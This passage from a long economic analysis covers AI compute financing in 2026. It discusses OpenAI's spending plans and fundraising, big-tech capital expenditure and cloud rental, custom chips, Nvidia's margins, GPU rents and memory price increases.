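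The $50 billion figure is the better guide to how much compute OpenAI can pay for, because most of the other $20 billion never reaches OpenAI. The partners probably also pay for the chips that serve those customers, so the lower figure makes OpenAI look somewhat weaker than it is. By either figure, OpenAI trails Anthropic, which reported a run rate of $81 billion for October.

### The compute plan to 2030

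OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal had a figure of $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). That is 43 percent more, though part of the increase may come from wording, since the later figure covers "infrastructure" as well as computing power. That same month, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a total of $750 billion. The plan was still about $750 billion on September 9, according to *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* (鲍 and 张), which also reports that OpenAI felt very short of compute.

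In the most recent estimate, made in November, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler expects OpenAI to spend $614 billion on computing infrastructure by 2030 under the contracts that it and its suppliers have disclosed (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). The estimate assumes every contract runs on schedule, so delays or cancellations would lower it. The yearly cost would peak at $184 billion in 2031. In the same month, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts, including optional amounts and payments due after 2030.

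| Figure | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| about $600 billion | February | OpenAI's public target for compute by 2030 |
| $856 billion | July | Computing power and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030, in a private presentation |
| about $750 billion | July and September | Compute spending by 2030, from press reports |
| $614 billion | November | Bernstein's estimate for disclosed contracts by 2030 |
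| $730.4 billion | November | Full value of signed contracts, whenever the payments fall |

If the July presentation and the Bernstein estimate are both roughly right, about $240 billion of the plan was not covered by any disclosed contract. OpenAI could probably drop that part fairly easily if money ran short.

In the July presentation, OpenAI also projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030 and a total cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If revenue grew at a steady rate from the $105 billion expected in 2027, it would total about $880 billion over the five years, two thirds of it in 2029 and 2030. OpenAI needs outside money mainly because its bills come due before the revenue arrives. It expects to burn $85 billion, almost a third of the five-year burn, by the end of 2027. The projected burn was lower than the $305 billion projected in May, even though the compute plan had grown.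 Stan attributes this to partners, who finance much of the construction.

### Investors, suppliers and lenders

OpenAI raised most of its money in 2026 by selling shares. In February, it announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment company SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). The round closed at $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell compute, supplied about two thirds of the money, and OpenAI announced compute deals with both at the same time as their investments.

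Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI equals 36 percent of the $138 billion that OpenAI has promised to pay Amazon for cloud services over eight years. In Anthropic's deals with Amazon and AMD, the suppliers put in up to a quarter of the price.

In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. According to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), the plan became a $30 billion share purchase in early 2026.

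AMD's deal with OpenAI instead gives the customer shares in the supplier. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last being $600. At that price the shares would be worth $96 billion, which OpenAI could use to pay for a large part of the chips, but this discount would shrink or disappear if AI shares fell.

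Selling chips for shares can be cheap for a chip maker. Suppose a chip sells for $10 and costs $3 to make. The maker buys $10 of its customer's shares, and the customer spends the money on a chip. The maker has spent $3 to get $10 of shares, so it loses money only if they fall by more than 70 percent. But if another buyer would have paid $10 in cash for the same chip, the shares have effectively cost the maker $10. Such deals are therefore cheapest for the maker when it has chips to spare, and in 2026 chips were scarce. It might still accept the higher cost to secure a large customer for later years or keep it from switching to a competitor's chips.

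Under the share rule, a dollar from a supplier buys a developer as many chips as a dollar from customers. Chip makers can therefore influence which developers have the money to bid, as well as who gets the chips.

Debt is a smaller part of OpenAI's own finances. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, but the companies that build its data centers borrow heavily. Oracle, a software and cloud company, has a contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion. 鲍 and 张 report that Oracle disclosed negative free cash flow of $23.7 billion with its fourth-quarter results and planned to raise about $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares. CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, had negative free cash flow of $5.7 billion in the second quarter and relies mainly on debt, customers' advance payments and share sales.

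### Who loses if the revenue does not come

OpenAI's shareholders would lose money first, and the newest would lose the most because they paid the highest price. Investors in the February round bought at a valuation of $852 billion, so they would lose money only if the shares fell more than about 30 percent from their latest price.

The next losses would depend on how easily OpenAI could leave its contracts, which outsiders mostly can't tell. AIStockWire reports that most of Anthropic's contract value is non-cancellable, while most of OpenAI's has no disclosed cancellation terms. OpenAI generally pays for compute as suppliers deliver it. If its income fell short, it could ask for later delivery or lower prices, and the supplier would have to accept or look for another tenant.

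That choice would be hardest for Oracle. OpenAI accounts for nearly half of the $638 billion of work that Oracle's customers have contracted for, and Oracle is paying for the buildings in advance. Oracle could rent the buildings to another developer if compute were still scarce, but OpenAI would be most likely to fall short when demand for AI was weak overall, and it would then be hard to find another tenant at the same price. Oracle's lenders and shareholders would bear much of the loss.

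Moerdler thinks the large cloud companies face little contract risk in the short term. He is more concerned about specialized suppliers that depend on expensive loans and steady rental income, and would suffer once the compute shortage eased. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, for example, is worth up to $22.4 billion, but that income is not guaranteed. Ehsan (2026) points out in *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* that Microsoft is OpenAI's partner and also rents computing to it. OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services. If OpenAI got into financial trouble, Microsoft would lose money on both its shares and its rent, but it has large profits from other businesses to absorb the loss.

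Chip makers would keep the cash from chips they have already sold. Nvidia would lose on its OpenAI shares and on future orders, but not on chips that Oracle has paid for.

### Why past revenue might decide little

OpenAI's finances point to a general objection to the reinvestment loop. A developer can spend money before earning it if investors believe that it will earn the money later. In 1958, the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that, in an idealized capital market, how a company pays for an investment doesn't affect whether the investment is worth making. If AI developers could raise money this easily, how many chips each could buy would depend on what investors expected it to earn from them. A developer with high revenue would have no advantage over a rival with equally good prospects and no revenue.

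In the market of 100 chips, suppose a leader earns 60, its rival earns 20, and both spend everything they earn on chips. Without outside money, the leader gets 75 chips. If investors give the rival 40 more to spend, each company spends 60 and gets 50 chips. The investors' money also raises the price the leader pays per chip from 0.8 to 1.2.

The third quarter of 2026 was close to this example. OpenAI's revenue was 41 percent lower than Anthropic's, but it spent about 44 percent more, $20.9 billion against $14.5 billion, excluding stock-based pay. Not all of this spending was on compute, and the two companies count partner sales differently, but the gap is too large to be explained by accounting differences.

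A company with outside money can also weaken a leader's income directly by cutting prices. OpenAI's revenue recovered partly because of aggressive price cuts, which it could afford because investors were covering its losses. In the same quarter, Anthropic's own price cuts slowed its growth. The evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI's prices forced Anthropic to cut its own, but they likely contributed, because customers can switch models easily.

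Raising money this way dilutes OpenAI's owners only slightly while investors are confident. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI could cover its $45 billion cash burn for 2026 by selling less than 4 percent of the company, or about 7 percent at half that valuation.

### When outside finance becomes scarce

The main reply to the objection is that real investors can refuse to invest at any price a company will accept. A developer with its own income can then keep buying chips while its rivals stop. In the market of 100 chips, if the rival's investors withdraw, the leader's share rises from 50 back to 75 percent and the price falls by a third. Earned income is worth most in a slump, when chips are cheap and fewer buyers are bidding.

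Outside finance also can't keep growing as fast as it has. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) found that the total capital OpenAI had received was growing 2.2-fold a year, and Anthropic's and xAI's more than threefold. If those trends continued, the three companies would have received about $780 billion by mid-2027, more than 60 percent of all the money in American venture capital funds. By 2033, they would have needed more than the world's total wealth. Heninger called these extrapolations reckless. They don't predict when the money will run out, but they imply that developers will have to pay for more of their growth from revenue well before then. Developers had already turned to sources other than venture capital, including sovereign wealth funds, and Anthropic has since raised money on the stock market.

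Investors became more cautious in autumn 2026. OpenAI began raising money again in September, seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. By the end of October, it had cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that some investors reduced their commitments as the deadline arrived. AI-linked shares fell sharply that day, after investors had spent a week questioning whether spending on data centers would earn enough. In early November, Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported that OpenAI had secured $11 billion.

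The shares kept falling. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, lost 5.5 percent, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, to slightly below its November 5 level, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

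At the start of December, OpenAI was still trying to fill the round and had given investors more time. One financial adviser said none of their wealthy clients had shown interest and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors, Faisal reports. OpenAI had also delayed its own listing until 2027, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported, and two investors thought it might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion.

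Anthropic's share sales raised more than ten times as much in the same weeks. Its valuation also fell short of what investors had first expected, and by early December had slipped further to $1.4 trillion. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that the two "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another" in value. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was 25 times its run rate of $50 billion, while Anthropic's was about 17 times its October run rate.

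Earned income therefore seems to have helped Anthropic by making outside money easier to get, which the objection does not account for. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic's buyers could resell their shares on a stock exchange, with at most a short lock-up for some of them, while OpenAI's investors have to wait for a listing. OpenAI had also already raised $122 billion that year, so some of its backers may have held as many of its shares as they wanted.

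The fall in AI shares had not visibly reduced OpenAI's purchases of compute by early December. Its spending sped up in the second half of the year, and it still expected to burn $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI's suppliers could raise money too. After raising funds in early November, Oracle had all the financing it needed for its current round of building, some of it from Oracle's own suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

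OpenAI raised about $133 billion in 2026, counting the $11 billion, and expects to burn a total of $85 billion in 2026 and 2027. If all the promised money arrives, it can pay for its plan through 2027 without raising more. To reach 2030 on its July projection, it would need roughly another $145 billion, minus whatever cash it had at the start of 2026. Raising that by selling shares would give new investors about 12 percent of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 23 percent at half that valuation. OpenAI would probably accept either price, so the plan depends on whether enough investors are willing to buy when it lists.

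## Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta as rival bidders

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for compute with four companies that had large incomes before they sold any AI. These four earn money from search, advertising, online shopping and office software, and in 2026 they are putting most of the cash from those businesses into data centers.

### What the giants spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The 2025 figures in the table are calculated back from reported growth rates.

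| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Planned for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $36 billion | $79 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $24 billion | $51 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $35 billion | $45 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $19 billion | $35 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $114 billion | $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's plan may cover its financial year ending in June 2027. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected to spend $91 billion to $93 billion that year, according to *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (Reuters, 2025).

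For 2027, Amazon has said only that it will spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet that its spending will "increase significantly". *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts Alphabet's spending at $300 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in total.

Not all of this spending goes to AI hardware. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites, and every company's total includes buildings. Alphabet said that about 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment. At Microsoft, about 75 percent of capital expenditure went to short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50 percent a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Each company therefore spent about $33 billion to $34 billion on such equipment, although Alphabet's total was $6 billion higher.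 Microsoft's spending on it roughly doubled in a year, while its total capital expenditure rose by only 30 percent.

### The income behind the bids

Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026, and it spent $42.4 billion more than that on property and equipment (Amazon, 2026). In the third quarter, its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), made $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion operating profit. The rest came from its shops and the services around them.

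Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter was 121 percent of its operating cash flow, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). This implies an operating cash flow of about $42 billion. Half of Alphabet's revenue came from Google Search. Meta earned $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue from advertising, according to *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026). Its free cash flow was −$2.1 billion, which implies an operating cash flow of about $33 billion. Microsoft made an operating profit of $45.9 billion and was the only one of the four companies that still had positive free cash flow.

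Anthropic had about $12.3 billion left for compute after its other costs in the same quarter. Alphabet had more than three times as much to spend.

AI also improves these companies' older businesses, and they can reinvest the gains in hardware. Meta uses AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and in the third quarter it showed 10 percent more advertisements at 14 percent higher prices. This lets Meta profit from compute without selling AI work. Its Muse AI models are still expensive to run, but it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

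### Who owns compute and who uses it

Much of the compute that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own runs other companies' AI. Dylan Patel said in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that the four companies had accounted for more than half of compute so far, but that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 would serve OpenAI and Anthropic, regardless of who built it.

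His figures in gigawatts suggest a slightly lower share. Each of the two developers started 2026 with about 2 gigawatts and would end it with nearly 6, so together they would add about 8 of the 30 gigawatts installed that year, or 27 percent. Dylan Patel expected them to take 40 to 50 percent of the 50 gigawatts added in 2027. If nothing slowed them down, they would control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028.

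They would fall short of a majority by power capacity alone. If they took 45 percent of the new capacity in 2027 and 75 percent of the 70 gigawatts he expected in 2028, they would have about 87 gigawatts out of just over 200. The forecast therefore depends on their chips being newer than everyone else's, since recent chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

Some companies use data centers that others own, mainly because data centers need a lot of money before they earn any. A tech giant can pay from its other income or borrow at low interest rates. Smaller cloud companies usually sign a customer first and borrow against the contract. Meta and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, build first and decide later whether to use the compute or rent it out.

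The boundary is blurred in other ways too. When Amazon runs Anthropic's models on its own chips and sells access to the models, Dylan Patel counts the chips as Anthropic's compute. Google, one of the largest owners of compute, also rents it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet expected lower profit margins in the third quarter because it was supplementing its own capacity with costlier capacity from other companies.

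Owners rent out compute when a tenant can earn more with it than they can. Dylan Patel put the usual cost of a megawatt at $10 million to $15 million a year, and said Anthropic's revenue per megawatt had reached as much as $50 million. But owners can raise the rent, and SpaceX charged Anthropic and Google between $25 million and $40 million per megawatt. At the higher price, it could recover the cost of the hardware in about a year. Patel thought the two developers would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70 percent of the world's compute in 2028. As in the market of 100 chips, a bidder that takes a very large share pushes up its own costs. An owner with spare compute could then collect much of what a better model earns without training one.

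### Competitor, landlord and shareholder

Google competes with Anthropic, rents compute to it and owns part of it. Google's Gemini app has 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google Cloud, whose customers include Anthropic, doubled its quarterly revenue in a year to $30.7 billion. Alphabet also reported an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings, which *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (정, 2026) attributes to its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic.

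Amazon has the same three interests, though it leans more toward selling other companies' models. Its Bedrock service offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Chinese developers. In *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 鲍 (2026) reports that chief executive Andy Jassy expects there to be six to eight leading models of similar quality within two or three years, and most businesses to use several. If that happens, a marketplace like Bedrock could do well whichever model sells best.

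Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of other income in the second quarter, mainly from its investment in Anthropic (Amazon, 2026). That was more than three times the operating profit of AWS in the same quarter. The gain was mostly on paper, so it did not pay for any chips, but Amazon could sell its Anthropic shares or borrow against them.

Microsoft rents compute to OpenAI, owns shares in it, and sells AI features in its office software. Its OpenAI stake affects its results much less than Amazon's stake in Anthropic affects Amazon's. The OpenAI stake added $207 million to Microsoft's profit in the third quarter of 2026, after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

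A tech giant that competes with an AI developer, rents hardware to it and owns shares in it has less reason to deny it hardware. If Google refused to rent to Anthropic in order to help Gemini, Google would lose the rent and reduce the value of its Anthropic shares. Google also has less reason to let Anthropic become independent, because Anthropic would stop paying rent once it owned enough hardware.

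### How rent pays for a rival's hardware

For each $100 of sales, AWS made about $39 of operating profit in the third quarter, and Google Cloud about $36. These profits already subtract depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out. Customers' payments therefore cover replacing the hardware they use and leave the cloud provider money to buy more.

Anthropic has committed at least $121 billion to Google's cloud. At Google Cloud's average margin, that would give Google about $44 billion of profit, almost enough to cover its third-quarter capital expenditure. Google would also keep the buildings, which it expects to last 7 to 40 years, while it writes off servers after six.

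OpenAI has promised to pay Amazon $138 billion over eight years, and Anthropic about $110 billion over roughly ten. If they paid in equal yearly amounts, Amazon would receive about $28 billion a year and make $11 billion of profit, enough to cover 5 percent of its planned capital expenditure for 2026. The profit could be smaller, since customers this large probably get discounts.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore pay for only a small part of Amazon's bidding, but their commitments are a large part of its reason to build. Amazon has $578 billion of signed cloud business still to deliver, and the two developers could account for up to 43 percent of it. Microsoft's backlog is $677 billion, and their commitments to it equal about 42 percent of that. The actual shares are lower if the developers have already paid part of what they promised.

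### Designing their own chips

Google designs AI chips called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon designs one called Trainium. Both pay manufacturers to make the chips, but they avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin.

In the market of 100 chips, suppose a giant spends 30 on chips of its own design while other buyers spend 70 on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia keeps half of that 70. The factories then receive 30 from the giant and 35 from the other buyers. If they divide their output in proportion to what they receive, the giant gets 30 of every 65 chips, or 46 percent, instead of the 30 percent it would get by buying from Nvidia. To get 46 percent of Nvidia's chips, it would have to double its spending.

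This assumes that the giant's chips are as good as Nvidia's and cost nothing to design. If each chip did only half as much work, the giant would be worse off than if it bought from Nvidia. Nvidia could also use part of its margin to reserve factory capacity, which would leave less for the others.

Amazon says that customers who used its own chips saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter, or about 4 percent of AWS revenue. The figure covers customers' savings, not Amazon's, and includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor, as well as Trainium. The amount customers committed to spend on the two chips rose more than twentyfold in a year. This is better evidence that the chips are competitive, though customers might accept chips in a shortage that they would otherwise reject.

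Google and Amazon are also turning their own chips into products. TPU sales helped drive Google Cloud's growth, and Amazon plans to sell Trainium outside its own data centers in late 2027. Anthropic leases and buys TPUs, and OpenAI is working on its own chips. A developer that buys a TPU still pays a margin, but part of it goes to Google instead of Nvidia. The developer saves money only if Google charges less than Nvidia for the same amount of computing.

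### How much revenue would match one giant

In the third quarter, Anthropic had 73 cents of each dollar of revenue left for compute. The table shows how much yearly revenue it would need, at that rate, to spend as much on compute as each rival plans to spend on capital expenditure, using the midpoint of the rival's range. The table also compares that revenue with Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion.

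| | Capital expenditure | Revenue needed | Multiple of October run rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, 2026 | $140 billion | $192 billion | 2.4 |
| Microsoft, 2026 | $170 billion | $233 billion | 2.9 |
| Google, 2026 | $200 billion | $274 billion | 3.4 |
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion | $301 billion | 3.7 |
| Google, 2027 (reported) | $300 billion | $411 billion | 5.1 |

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 60 percent every quarter from October's rate for its 2027 total to match Amazon's 2026 spending. Matching $300 billion would take about 77 percent a quarter. Revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third. At 47 percent a quarter, Anthropic would take in about $232 billion in 2027, enough to match what Microsoft planned to spend a year earlier.

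The developer compares much better with its rivals if it rents hardware. Dylan Patel put the cost of servers and networking at $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, so Amazon's $220 billion would buy at most about 5 gigawatts. Renting that much at his usual price would cost about $61 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic could afford from its October income.

However, Amazon can add the same amount again the next year. To keep up, Anthropic would have to increase its rent by another $61 billion each year, which would take about $84 billion of extra revenue a year. At the prices SpaceX charged, 5 gigawatts would cost between $122 billion and $196 billion a year, which would remove much of the advantage of renting.

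### What could make the giants stop bidding

The four companies' spending has grown faster than the cash their businesses generate. Their combined free cash flow over the past year fell to $62 billion from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald, and was negative in the latest quarter at Amazon, Google and Meta. 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings expects these four companies as well as Oracle and SpaceX to have negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

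Alphabet has already turned to outside finance. It raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, and in the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, and $12.4 billion of stock. Dylan Patel expects the industry will need to borrow about $5 trillion toward $11 trillion of capital expenditure between 2024 and 2029. Meta had recently borrowed at 5 to 6 percent, and he thought it would happily pay 8 percent because the added compute could earn so much. That increase would make borrowing more expensive for everyone else.

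Shareholders were less enthusiastic about the spending. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11 percent after its third-quarter results, erasing more than $280 billion in market value, and Amazon's fell 7 percent, though slower growth in search and weak retail sales also worried investors. Microsoft's shares rose about 2 percent after it reported strong cloud growth and spent $5 billion less than analysts expected. Amazon and Alphabet still kept their spending plans for the year, and Meta raised the bottom of its planned range. Investors have little direct power over Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. They have more influence over a company that wants to sell them new shares, because a lower share price means it must issue more shares to buy each chip, which dilutes its existing owners.

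Even without outside finance, the four companies would be formidable bidders. Amazon's operations generate $168 billion in cash a year. At their third-quarter rates, Alphabet's would generate about $169 billion and Meta's $131 billion, and Microsoft can cover its planned spending of $170 billion. The total of about $640 billion is only an eighth less than they plan to spend in 2026. Losing access to lenders and new shareholders would matter much more in 2027. If their cash flow grew 29 percent, as Amazon's did over the past year, they would fall about $180 billion short of the $1 trillion Fitzgerald expects them to spend.

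AI could also reduce the income that these companies use to fund their bids. A developer that took customers from Google Search, for example, would gain revenue while shrinking Google's budget. Search revenue grew 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third, and investors worried that AI assistants were replacing searches. So far there is little sign of this, since search revenue is still growing and Alphabet's chief executive said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

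Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have the strongest reason to cut back their spending if OpenAI or Anthropic could not pay for the compute they have ordered. Microsoft, whose free cash flow is still positive, would be better placed than either developer to buy cheap chips in the slump that followed.

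## What chip and memory makers charged as AI spending rose

When AI developers and large cloud companies almost double their spending in a year, their suppliers can make more hardware or charge more for the same amount. Nvidia mostly sold more hardware and kept about the same share of each dollar of sales. Memory makers raised their prices several-fold, and makers of cheap phones lost much of their memory supply.

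### How Nvidia's revenue divides

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers, and a net income of $65.3 billion. The table compares this with the same quarter in the two previous years, using figures from Nvidia (2025). The cost of production, which includes what Nvidia pays chip factories and memory makers, can be calculated from the *gross margin*, the percentage of revenue left after that cost.

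| Quarter ending in October | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $35.1 billion | $57.0 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Cost of production | $8.9 billion | $15.2 billion | $29.2 billion |
| Gross profit | $26.2 billion | $41.8 billion | $86.6 billion |
| Gross margin | 74.6% | 73.4% | 74.8% |
| Operating profit | $21.9 billion | $36.0 billion | $77.5 billion |

Customers paid Nvidia $58.8 billion more in the 2026 quarter than a year earlier. About $14 billion of that went into making the products, and the other $44.8 billion, or 76 percent, was gross profit.

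Nvidia kept almost as large a share of each dollar in 2024, when its revenue was less than a third as high. If output had been fixed, as in the market of 100 chips, all the extra money would have become profit and the margin would have jumped. Instead, Nvidia spent 92 percent more on production than a year before. Higher memory prices explain some of that increase, but the newest chips do several times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so the compute customers received probably more than doubled.

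A developer that spends $100 of its income on Nvidia hardware therefore gets products that cost about $25 to make. Most of the other $75 or so leaves the reinvestment loop. Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in dividends and share purchases in the quarter, almost as much as it spent on production. Some money comes back to AI companies. In July, Nvidia had promised $25 billion of future investments, mainly in AI developers, companies that finance data centers and other private firms, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

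Cheaper chips would not have given developers much more compute in 2026. Factories were already busy, so a price cut would have left buyers with more money to bid for the same chips. Over several years a price cut could matter more, because buyers could spend the savings on buildings, power or orders for new factory capacity.

### The price of a chip and of the work it does

Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), cost about $30,000 in 2023. Nvidia now expects a planned data-center campus in Ohio to hold about 1.5 million of its GPUs and to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion for each generation of hardware. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, though the total probably includes networking and other equipment.

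At that price, the later chip is cheaper per unit of computing if it does more than about 4.4 times the work of an H100. It should easily do so, because Nvidia brings out new products every year and the first of these data centers should be ready in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028. The price of a chip has therefore risen steeply while the price of a given amount of computing has fallen.

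Recent price changes have slowed that fall. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that some customers have received notice of AI server price increases above 15 percent because of memory costs. Rising costs also led Nvidia to revise its prices for the financial year starting in early 2027, according to Shilov's (2026) *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

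A company with a 75 percent gross margin charges $4 for every $1 of production cost. To keep that margin, it must raise the price by $4 for each extra $1 it spends on memory. If it raises the price by only $1, its profit per chip stays the same but its margin falls. Nvidia had expected its margin to fall to 74.0 percent in the October quarter, but the margin barely moved. That suggests Nvidia has been protecting its margin, although its accounts may not yet include the most expensive memory.

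### What GPUs rent for

Rents for Nvidia's H100 chip have swung much more than the company's margin. The AI entrepreneur Eugene Cheah wrote in October 2024 that an H100 had rented for $8 an hour a year earlier, if one was available, and now cost about $2 on resale markets. In October 2026, an index of actual rentals from smaller cloud companies was $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

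At $2.74 an hour, a chip in constant use earns $24,000 a year, or 80 percent of its 2023 price, before electricity and other costs. The H100 Shulman imagined, doing the work of a $100-an-hour professional, would earn 36 times as much.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, rent for much more. In late November, the B200 cost $9.52 an hour and the B300 cost $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). On paper a B200 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so it costs around $4.20 for each H100-equivalent. Customers may be paying extra for its larger memory and faster links. The comparison is rough, though, because the H100 and B200 prices come from different indexes.

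These rents are also far above what most large developers pay. If a B200 and its share of the server and cooling draw about 2 kilowatts, the usual price of $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt equals $2.30 to $3.40 an hour per B200. The $25 million to $40 million that SpaceX charged Anthropic and Google equals $5.70 to $9.10. A developer that needs a B200 immediately may therefore pay about three times what it would have paid under a long contract signed before construction.

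### Memory

AI processors need *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips mounted beside the processor. DRAM is the working memory in computers and phones. Micron has said that making HBM takes about three times as much factory capacity as making ordinary DRAM that stores the same amount of data, so AI orders use up capacity quickly.

Dylan Patel says memory makers made no money on memory for AI in 2023. By 2026 he thought they were capturing much more of the value than the chip manufacturer TSMC.

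In late 2025, demand from AI data centers began to exceed the supply of DRAM, according to *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) by the market-research firm IDC. By August 2026, phone makers were paying over four times as much as a year earlier for DRAM and for NAND, the memory that stores files, IDC (2026) found. HBM prices seem to have risen more slowly, perhaps because suppliers negotiate them well in advance. South Korean newspapers reported in late 2025 that SK Hynix would charge Nvidia about 50 percent more for the next generation of HBM than for the current one.

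When prices rise suddenly, almost all of the increase becomes profit, because the factory costs the same to run. SK Hynix's operating profit was 47 percent of its revenue when the shortage began in the third quarter of 2025. If its prices had then doubled with no change in output or costs, that share would have been about 73 percent. Micron had more room to improve, with a share of 32 percent in its quarter to August 2025. Over about the same period, the share was 51 percent at TSMC and 63 percent at Nvidia.

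TSMC has raised its prices very slowly, according to Dylan Patel, while makers of memory and of substrates, the boards on which finished chips sit, have raised theirs quickly. TSMC's wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes processors, are a small part of the cost of AI hardware. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems takes about 61,000 of them and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, according to figures Dwarkesh Patel quoted from their earlier interview. If a processor wafer costs about $20,000, a common estimate for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, the processor wafers cost $1.2 billion, compared with $40 billion to $50 billion for the gigawatt's servers and networking.

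TSMC could double its wafer price and raise the cost of the hardware by only about 3 percent, if Nvidia passed on no more than the extra cost. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging that joins processors to HBM, so it could charge more for that too. It has probably held back on price because it depends on a few customers that design their chips around its factories years ahead and might turn to a competitor if they felt exploited.

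### Phones and computers

Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the world's available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to IDC's latest forecast, described in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

| | 2025 | 2027 (forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- |
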